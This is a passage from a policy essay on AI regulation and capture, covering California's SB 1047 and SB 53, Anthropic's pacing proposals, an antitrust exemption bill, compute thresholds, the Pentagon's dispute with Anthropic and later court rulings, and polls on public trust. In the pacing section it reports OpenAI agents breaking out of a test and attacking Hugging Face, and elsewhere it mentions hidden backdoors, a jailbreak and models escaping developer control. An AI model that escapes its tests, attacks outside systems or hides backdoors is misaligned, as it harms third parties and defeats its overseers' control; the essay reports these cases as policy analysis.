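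Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. His objection was almost the opposite of the complaint that the bill was too hard on small developers.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires much less. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the audits, the shutdown duty and the requirement to take reasonable care. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if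 they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

Sacks's complaint in October 2025 that Anthropic was damaging the startup ecosystem was largely about this law, but the law's text gives him little support. Few companies of any size could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations in 2025, and the law mostly requires those that could to publish documents. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state laws, and fifty different sets of rules could burden a small company even if each was light. That objection is to the number of laws, though, and would apply equally if Anthropic had endorsed none of them.

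The revenue threshold has also shrunk relative to Anthropic's revenue. When Sacks made his accusation, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $7 billion, or 14 times the threshold. By August 2026 it was $65 billion, or 130 times the threshold, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune. A rival with less than a hundredth of Anthropic's revenue could now owe the same duties. But at that rate Anthropic takes in the equivalent of the maximum fine about every eight minutes, which is a reason to worry that the law is too weak to restrain it.

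### A power to block models

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He said Anthropic had favoured it earlier because nobody knew which risks would appear first, and a detailed law might have forced companies to spend their effort on the wrong ones. He now thought the risks were clear enough to regulate frontier models more like aircraft. Under his proposal, an approved outside tester would examine every model above a computing threshold for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research in ways that worsen the other dangers. The government could block a model that failed, or have it withdrawn.

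Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Dario Amodei's plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared the plan to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics, and named restrictions on open-source models as the plan's first pillar.

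Two of Amodei's proposals would be much harder on developers of open-weight models than on other developers, though he did not propose banning such models. One is the power to withdraw a model after release. Since nobody can recall published parameters, a cautious tester would demand more proof of safety from an open-weight developer before release. The other would require developers of advanced models to protect their parameters from theft. Taken literally, this would rule out publishing them, and his essay makes no exception for open-weight models.

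Anthropic does not publish the parameters of its leading models, so it would give up less than an open-weight rival under either rule. But an honest regulator might want both rules too. Whether they are worth the loss of competition depends on how dangerous the models are.

The argument resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said several people he trusted had told him Amodei said that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's account is hearsay, and even if Amodei made the remark, it would be a prediction about where AI was heading. Baker would still need evidence that Anthropic was using regulation to bring that about.

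Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or training spending, or applied only to the most capable models. According to Lawfare, Amodei also repeatedly asks lawmakers elsewhere in his writing to spare young companies that are not working at the frontier. He also acknowledged that AI tends to concentrate economic power because computing is so expensive, and said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models", a more accommodating position than the list in his June essay.

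Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval and that China would not impose the same delay on itself. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, queues hurt newcomers more than established companies even when officials are honest, which supports part of this objection. In Fortune's account, neither Sacks nor Amodei estimated what compliance would cost or how long approval would take, and those figures would be the best evidence of who was right about competition.

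Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replied to Sacks with examples from other industries. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although all must follow food safety and labour rules. Kahn conceded that large chains probably comply more easily, but argued that the public is still better off with the rules. The car industry is concentrated, but he did not think regulation was the main reason. He also pointed out that China already regulates some uses of AI more strictly than the United States does.

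Kahn's comparison is good evidence that safety rules and competition can coexist. But restaurants are a poor guide to how much competition would survive in frontier AI, because they are cheap to open and inspectors know what a clean kitchen looks like. Cars are a closer comparison, since a new manufacturer needs a lot of money before it sells anything. But rules for cars developed over decades, while Amodei wanted a testing system for models that may be obsolete within a year.

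### Permission to slow down together

In September, Amodei (2026) made a different kind of request in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that, in July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. His plan began with "embedded evaluators", outside experts with the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to accepting unilaterally. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states such as China.

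The second step raises a problem under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Felstead (2026) had already warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Good intentions may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

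Amodei said some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors away. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks until better leadership arrived in Washington.

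Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already introduced a bill on the subject, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. An amendment that Representative Bob Latta drafted for the U.S. House (2026) in June has much of the same wording. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

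The bill would protect companies that share information about certain AI security risks, including theft by foreign adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, but only if the companies first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction. In court, companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial.

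These conditions are stricter than "a broad exemption" suggests, but they have gaps. The companies must notify the Justice Department but need not wait for its approval. The bill sets no time limit on an agreement. It also requires the government to keep the notices secret, so a customer or competitor with the right to sue might never learn what the companies had agreed to. The clause that rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts refers only to information sharing. A company that used an agreed delay to divide a market could still lose its protection for having a second purpose, but only if someone found out.

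*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a press release from Senator Schiff's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against "distillation", in which a foreign developer sends a model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The office's one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. One bullet point in the press release mentions the power to agree on delays, so the sponsors did not hide it, but a reader would not expect it from the bill's title or the senators' remarks.

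Google was the only frontier developer among the bill's listed endorsers, and in its statement it mentioned shared intelligence, standards and benchmarks but not delays. Several groups that campaign on AI safety also endorsed the bill. This coalition resembles Yandle's alliance of Baptists and bootleggers, except that the bill would restrain only those who agreed to be restrained.

The more serious danger is that the agreement would work as a cartel, rather than as the "moat" that companies are accused of digging. A moat keeps newcomers out, but a developer that stayed out of the agreement could continue at full speed and catch up. If two leading developers are each about to spend $5 billion on a new model mainly because the other is, an agreement to wait six months lets both keep their money longer and go on selling their current models, while their customers wait for better ones. Amodei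 wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure companies that might take part, but it also means that their support for the plan is weak evidence of sincerity.

The companies may not need a new law just to share information. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies announced that sharing information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to cause legal trouble if properly designed, and the Justice Department can review a planned agreement in advance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from pretense. Advance review would take longer than a notice, but it would let officials object before the companies slowed anything down.

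### Rules that slow their proponent

Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, responded to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. In a newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He described the essay's plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", because it would require rivals to adopt practices that Anthropic had already paid for.

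Karpf's most detailed objection was to the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit supervisors. Karpf expected evaluators to earn far less than the engineers they worked beside and eventually to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. On this point he feared that the rule would not restrain Anthropic enough, whereas Sacks feared that Anthropic's rules would overly restrict everyone else.

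Karpf also wrote that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essays. In the June essay, he asks for a government power to block models, and in the September essay, he calls on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Karpf is right that Anthropic's voluntary commitment has no legal force until governments impose that requirement.

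A coalition of organisations made the same demand more forcefully that month in a letter to the Senate, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", and asked for mandatory standards set by the government. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, all of which had endorsed the antitrust bill in July. They evidently saw no contradiction in letting companies agree to slow down but not write the standards. Sacks also distrusted the companies, but his distrust led him to ask for less regulation.

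Anthropic sold shares to the public that autumn and then announced measures that would slow its own work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, among other rules. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successor, and would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

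These delays are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because rivals can use the time to catch up. But outsiders can't easily judge how much Anthropic gives up, since they don't know whether the training run would have been ready in November. The 14-day wait applies to research, so Anthropic need not lose any sales. Parekh also cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Whether a company feared losing its lead or wanted to hold its competitors back, it would accept a longer delay only if they had to accept it too.

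Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. A single morning's price also reflects everything else investors were thinking about, including a fall in the share price the week before, so the rise does not prove that slowing down is profitable.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with most of the proposed rules but doubts Anthropic's account of itself. He concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures outsiders cannot see. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" in Washington. Any strategy Anthropic may have for capturing Congress had not worked by December 2026.

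### The line at 10^26 operations

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure affects several of these rules. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high, because better methods had contributed more to recent progress than extra computing had.

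SB 53 defines a frontier model by that figure, counting the original training and later modifications. If Kaplan counted the same way, the law did not require Anthropic to publish a report on most of its 2026 models, however capable they were. Anthropic would still need a safety framework if it had trained at least one model above the threshold. Otherwise it would have no obligations under the law, which it helped to pass. SB 1047 would not have covered those models either, roughly as Newsom predicted in his veto.

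This weakens the charge that the computing threshold was meant to hurt startups. A newcomer that matched those Claude models with as little computing would also be exempt, even if it had billions in revenue. But the threshold could give Anthropic another advantage. If Anthropic trained a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and a less efficient competitor needed 1.6 × 10^26 to reach the same ability, the law would cover only the competitor's model, although the two would be equally dangerous.

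A fixed threshold also becomes looser with time. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train now, one with the same abilities and dangers would take 0.5 × 10^26 next year and fall outside the law. California anticipated some of this, and SB 53 requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027.

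Lawmakers could lower the threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A lower threshold would cover frontier models that need less computing power, but it would also cover more ordinary models from smaller companies, so the revenue exemption would matter more. Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on what a model can do. That would match the danger more closely, but a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied, and somebody would have to choose the tests. The frontier companies know the most about testing, so they would probably have a lot of influence over which tests were chosen.

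Kaplan's disclosure is evidence against the theory that Anthropic chose the threshold to escape it. Outsiders had been overestimating the computing behind Claude, and a company that wanted to keep a hidden exemption could have left them uncorrected. The disclosure also undermines the computing threshold in Amodei's June proposal, unless that threshold is set well below 10^26.

### Lobbying for weaker rules

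Companies have also tried to stop or soften safety rules, and the evidence for this is at least as good. During the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency and to stop the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. TechCrunch reported in August 2024 that lawmakers had weakened the bill on Anthropic's advice. This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because a company asked for a change in its own favour and got it. People dispute whether the change was against the public interest. Anthropic argued that the original version would have punished companies for breaking rules that nobody yet knew how to write.

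In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's equivalent of California's SB 53. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The spending shows that both sides cared about the outcome, but it does not show whether they believed their public arguments, because the money would be equally useful to them either way.

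Anthropic has lobbied Congress for a bill that would add some AI regulation and limit other regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that in October 2026 Politico obtained the confidential bill, which the company had been showing to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model, but only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

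A high bar for blocking a model protects every developer from arbitrary officials, including developers that publish open-weight models. It also protects Anthropic, whose models are among the most likely to be blocked. The clause on state laws seems at odds with an essay Amodei published a month later. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". The two positions are compatible if the bill overrides only a few state laws, but critics who suspected Anthropic of wanting a weak national standard had reason to ask which laws it would override.

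### Why motives stay hidden

That confidential draft is the nearest thing in the AI disputes to the private papers that exposed Philip Morris. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it contained the proposals that the company had been promoting publicly since June. It would have been strong evidence of pretext if the private text had dropped the exemptions that Amodei praised in public, but nothing Politico reported suggests that it did. However, Anthropic wrote the draft bill to persuade members of Congress, so it would have left out any plan to ruin its competitors.

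Essays, testimony and press releases reveal even less about a company's motives, because executives have reason to write much the same thing whether or not they are honest. A company may also have more than one motive. The researcher who drafts a threshold may be thinking about biological weapons, a colleague in sales about a rival, and the chief executive about both. Nobody has yet obtained lobbying files from the leading AI developers to compare with Philip Morris's.

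The effects of the rules are easier to judge. Sacks was right that Anthropic has influenced state laws, and the company says so. But the text of SB 53 offers little support for his claim that those laws damage startups. The critics have a stronger case about open-weight models, which Amodei's June plan would burden more than Anthropic's own, and about the antitrust bill, which could let a cartel operate behind secret notices. Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, neither measure would count as capture unless it was also bad for the public, and that depends on how dangerous the models are. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that Anthropic did not invent the danger, since the agents belonged to its main competitor.

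Drafting records could provide better evidence about a company's motives, including evidence in its favour. For example, proof that Anthropic had privately argued for a rule its own sales staff opposed would count strongly in its favour.

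## AI governments accused of using safety and security as cover

A government that punishes a company may have to justify its decision to a judge and hand over the documents behind it, while a company can usually keep its reasons private. The Trump administration had to do this in 2026 because of a dispute over a military contract, and the resulting record reveals more about officials' motives than anyone yet knows about those of AI companies.

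### A contract dispute becomes a security risk

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how those terms led to a lawsuit. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

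On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

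Hegseth, in turn, accused Anthropic of using a pretext. He wrote that it had hidden behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that its "true objective" was a veto over military operations. The charge has some basis, because Anthropic did want the final say over two kinds of use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that officials would have to call the company to request an exception. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not see how the military used Claude. It also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company trying to control military operations would be unlikely to do.

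Michael set out the Pentagon's stated reason in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation, or hide biases and backdoors in it. The government stopped defending the first claim during the lawsuit, after Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

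The concern about hidden behaviour in Claude is harder to dismiss, since a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company. Distrust can be a sincere security reason, because a buyer who cannot fully inspect a product has to rely on the seller. But the evidence for distrusting Anthropic was weak. It was mainly the company's terms, its statements to the press and a question one of its executives had asked about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic's public objections were little sign that it would resort to secret sabotage.

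*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a better case for the government than the memo does. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank whose senior fellow Joel Thayer supported the Pentagon in court, accepts that judges may review claims of national security. It argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a vital tool. Commanders do need to know in advance what they can rely on. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but not to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

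### How a judge tests a stated reason

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She applied two tests of the government's motives.

The first is for retaliation against free speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that motive. It argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

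The second test comes from a Supreme Court case, Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* explains that the commerce secretary wanted to ask about citizenship in the census and said the answers would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court found a "significant mismatch" between the decision and that explanation, and held that agencies must give genuine reasons for important decisions. A judge can apply this test without discovering the real reason, by comparing the official explanation with the record of how officials reached the decision and rejecting the explanation if the two don't match.

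Officials may still start with a preferred outcome. In Biden v. Texas (2022), the Supreme Court accepted a decision that an agency had spent six weeks reconsidering, even though the agency's leaders had favoured the outcome beforehand. Michael, by contrast, wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and the formal designation followed a day later.

Lin found other signs of pretext. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while still negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure was available but didn't discuss any, although the law required him to. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

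The email is the most damaging evidence, because the government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If Michael believed that, a new contract would not have removed the danger. Lin also thought Hegseth contradicted himself by calling Anthropic a threat while threatening to declare it essential. This point is weaker, because a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious.

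Lin ruled separately that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. The company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. If the Pentagon had asked first, Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to installed models. A hearing, an element of procedural justice, might have corrected a mistake as well as made the decision look fairer.

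### Why another court disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had made two designations under separate laws (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Lin cancelled one, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems.

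According to the Clearinghouse court-case database entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under the law or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The wording of the two laws probably explains some of the disagreement. The law Lin applied concerns sabotage by "an adversary", a strange description of an American contractor with a security clearance. The 2018 law before the appeals court refers to "any person". In early September, the government had told the appeals judges that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)).

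The case before Lin also covered more of the government's actions than the case in Washington, which was about what the Pentagon and its contractors could use for Pentagon work. Her case included Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for the ban. These two measures were the most sweeping and came with the angriest language.

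None of this fully explains the difference, because Anthropic alleged unconstitutional retaliation in both courts. The judges also disagreed about how far to defer to the military. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict. In May Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the Pentagon could simply choose not to buy Claude if it was unsuitable (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

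Trump v. Hawaii (2018), a case about restrictions on entering the United States, is a strong precedent for deference. The Supreme Court asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to its stated security aim. A policy can pass that test even if the officials behind it had another motive, so a deferential court will miss some pretexts. Stricter review, though, will sometimes block a sincere precaution. Justice Clarence Thomas also argued in his dissent in the census case that political opponents can always accuse an administration of bad faith.

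Just Security proposes that judges should defer when officials decide which tools the military may use, but compare the explanation with the record when officials impose a punishment. The two rulings together came fairly close to this. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own work, but it could not make contractors cut all their ties with Anthropic. (The article itself would treat the designation as part of the punishment.)

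On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The September ruling is a setback for the company's claim of retaliation, but a finding that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds does not prove that Hegseth acted on them.

The designation alarmed people who often disagree with each other. The court's docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the free-market Cato Institute, 149 former judges and a group of OpenAI and Google employees. The employees' support is the most interesting because their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. However, the briefs come only from people who cared enough to file them, so they don't measure opinion across the industry.

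### Voluntary access and a compulsory withdrawal

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI models. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order called the framework voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement. An article in Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a supporting statute, and the order cited none.

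Export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, already gave the government another way to keep a model off the market. The Commerce Department used them against Anthropic on 12 June. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using the newly released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models from all its customers until 1 July.

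The concern behind the ban may well have been sound. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the ban was apparently triggered by a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on an earlier Mythos model before letting outsiders use it to defend important software, so the company also treated this kind of capability as unusually sensitive. If the public version's safeguards had failed, the government could not have waited for Congress to write a law.

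Transformer nevertheless called the decision "entirely arbitrary". The government had not run a formal test or agreed on a threshold for danger, and it was using export law for a purpose it was not designed for. Since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

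Officials' treatment of a company they have no quarrel with is better evidence of their motives. Suppose an observer thinks officials are equally likely to be acting on danger or on hostility. She expects officials acting on danger to restrict a risky model 80% of the time, whoever made it. She expects hostile officials to restrict a risky model 80% of the time if it comes from a company they dislike, but only 10% of the time if it comes from a friendly one. If they restrict the disliked company's model, she learns nothing about their motives, because both kinds of official would do so equally often. If they restrict the friendly company's model, she should raise her estimate that they are acting on danger from 50% to 89%.

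Something like this happened two weeks later, on 26 June, when OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). Because OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon in February, just as Anthropic lost its place, the restriction counts against the theory that the export ban was only revenge. This evidence is weaker than in the example, because officials pressured OpenAI before a release, whereas they forced Anthropic to withdraw models its customers were already using.

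The pressure on both companies also makes it hard to believe that cooperation is "voluntary". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best models for 19 days has a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the order says about licences.

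The terms of this cooperation are secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of tests could show attackers which weaknesses the government had found or was looking for. But the government could publish which models the framework covers, how long a review may last and how a developer can appeal, all without revealing the tests. A committee with access to classified evidence reached a similar view about encryption in the 1990s. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision follows a rule or settles a grudge. This also hurts honest officials,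 who have no published rule to cite when a company accuses them of favouritism.

The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That looks inconsistent if the worry is about what a model can do, since anyone can download an open one. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, gave the innocent explanation that a scheme built on cooperation was never going to reach Chinese developers. The omission makes it less likely that the framework is a favour to the leading American companies, because they face demands that their open-weight competitors escape.

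Before Trump signed the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is too strong, but the warning does not depend on anyone's present motives. The institute noted that a centre in the Commerce Department had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, with the companies' agreement, and that developers could extend this arrangement without a new law. This would give officials less power to abuse, but it would also leave them unable to stop a company that refused to take part.

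### A morally binding pledge

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, company heads and the president signed a "morally binding" pledge. Critics said the pledge gave official standing to self-regulation. They now suspected the government of helping companies avoid control, which was almost the opposite of the charge they had made in June.

One argument for a pledge is that it can take effect without waiting for Congress and gives officials no new legal power that a later administration could misuse. By Beetham's reasoning about public consent, a company head who signs in front of the president is committed, whatever the motive, and becomes easier to criticise for breaking the pledge.

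But a moral obligation carries no fine, and no court can enforce it. Holding a company to it depends on others discovering a breach and caring enough to react. An outside inspector with access to the companies and freedom to publish would make that more likely. If the companies report on themselves, the main effect of the president's signature may be to persuade the public that somebody is in charge. That would be the "veneer of safety" that Deepak P. feared, even if everyone who signed was sincere.

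The president's role in the pledge also raises a fairness problem. The same administration can praise a company for keeping its word, ask it to delay a model or shut it out of government contracts. If officials condemn breaches only by companies they dislike, the pledge will look like another way to reward friends.

### What the American cases leave open

All three episodes took place within about seven months under one administration, and two centred on the same company. They cannot show how often governments use safety as cover, because careful uses of security powers seldom reach the courts or the news, and well-hidden pretexts may not either. They also cannot show how a regulator would behave where the law sets out the regulator's tests and gives companies a right of appeal.

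They are also poor evidence about what causes distrust. The dealings with Anthropic involved secrecy, wide discretion and an open feud all at once, so nobody can say how much suspicion each produced. Many Americans also already had firm opinions about Trump. Lin's ruling is about why officials acted, and neither she nor the appeals judges had reason to ask whether the public believed the officials.

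## What surveys and focus groups show about public trust

In June 2018 the polling company YouGov asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various organisations to manage AI in the public's best interests. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports that 41% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies", compared with 26% for the federal government. No organisation had the confidence of a majority. AI developers were so little known then that the survey had to explain what OpenAI was, describing it as a non-profit.

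By September 2026 only 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its question differs too much from Zhang and Dafoe's to show that confidence in the industry had almost halved. Zhang and Dafoe asked about confidence in technology companies to do a particular task, while Quinnipiac asked about general trust in the companies' leaders. Even in the 2018 survey, respondents had less confidence in each big company named than in "tech companies" as a group.

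### Whom people would choose as a regulator

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October, let respondents pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside the government and the AI industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, each got 21%. Another 17% trusted none of the bodies on the list.

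About four in five respondents left AI companies out even though they had three choices. But the result for independent experts is less impressive than it looks, because the option names no real body that could have disappointed anyone and "independent" is a flattering word. Experts also cannot fine a company or block a model unless a government gives them that power, which would make them something like the second option. The answers are probably better evidence of the qualities people want in a regulator than of which institution they would accept.

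Opinion is more divided when people can choose only one body to monitor AI safety. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* describes an online survey of 1,000 American adults on 18 August 2026, which found no consensus. Only 18% chose a coalition of AI companies, compared with 29% of those who use AI every day.

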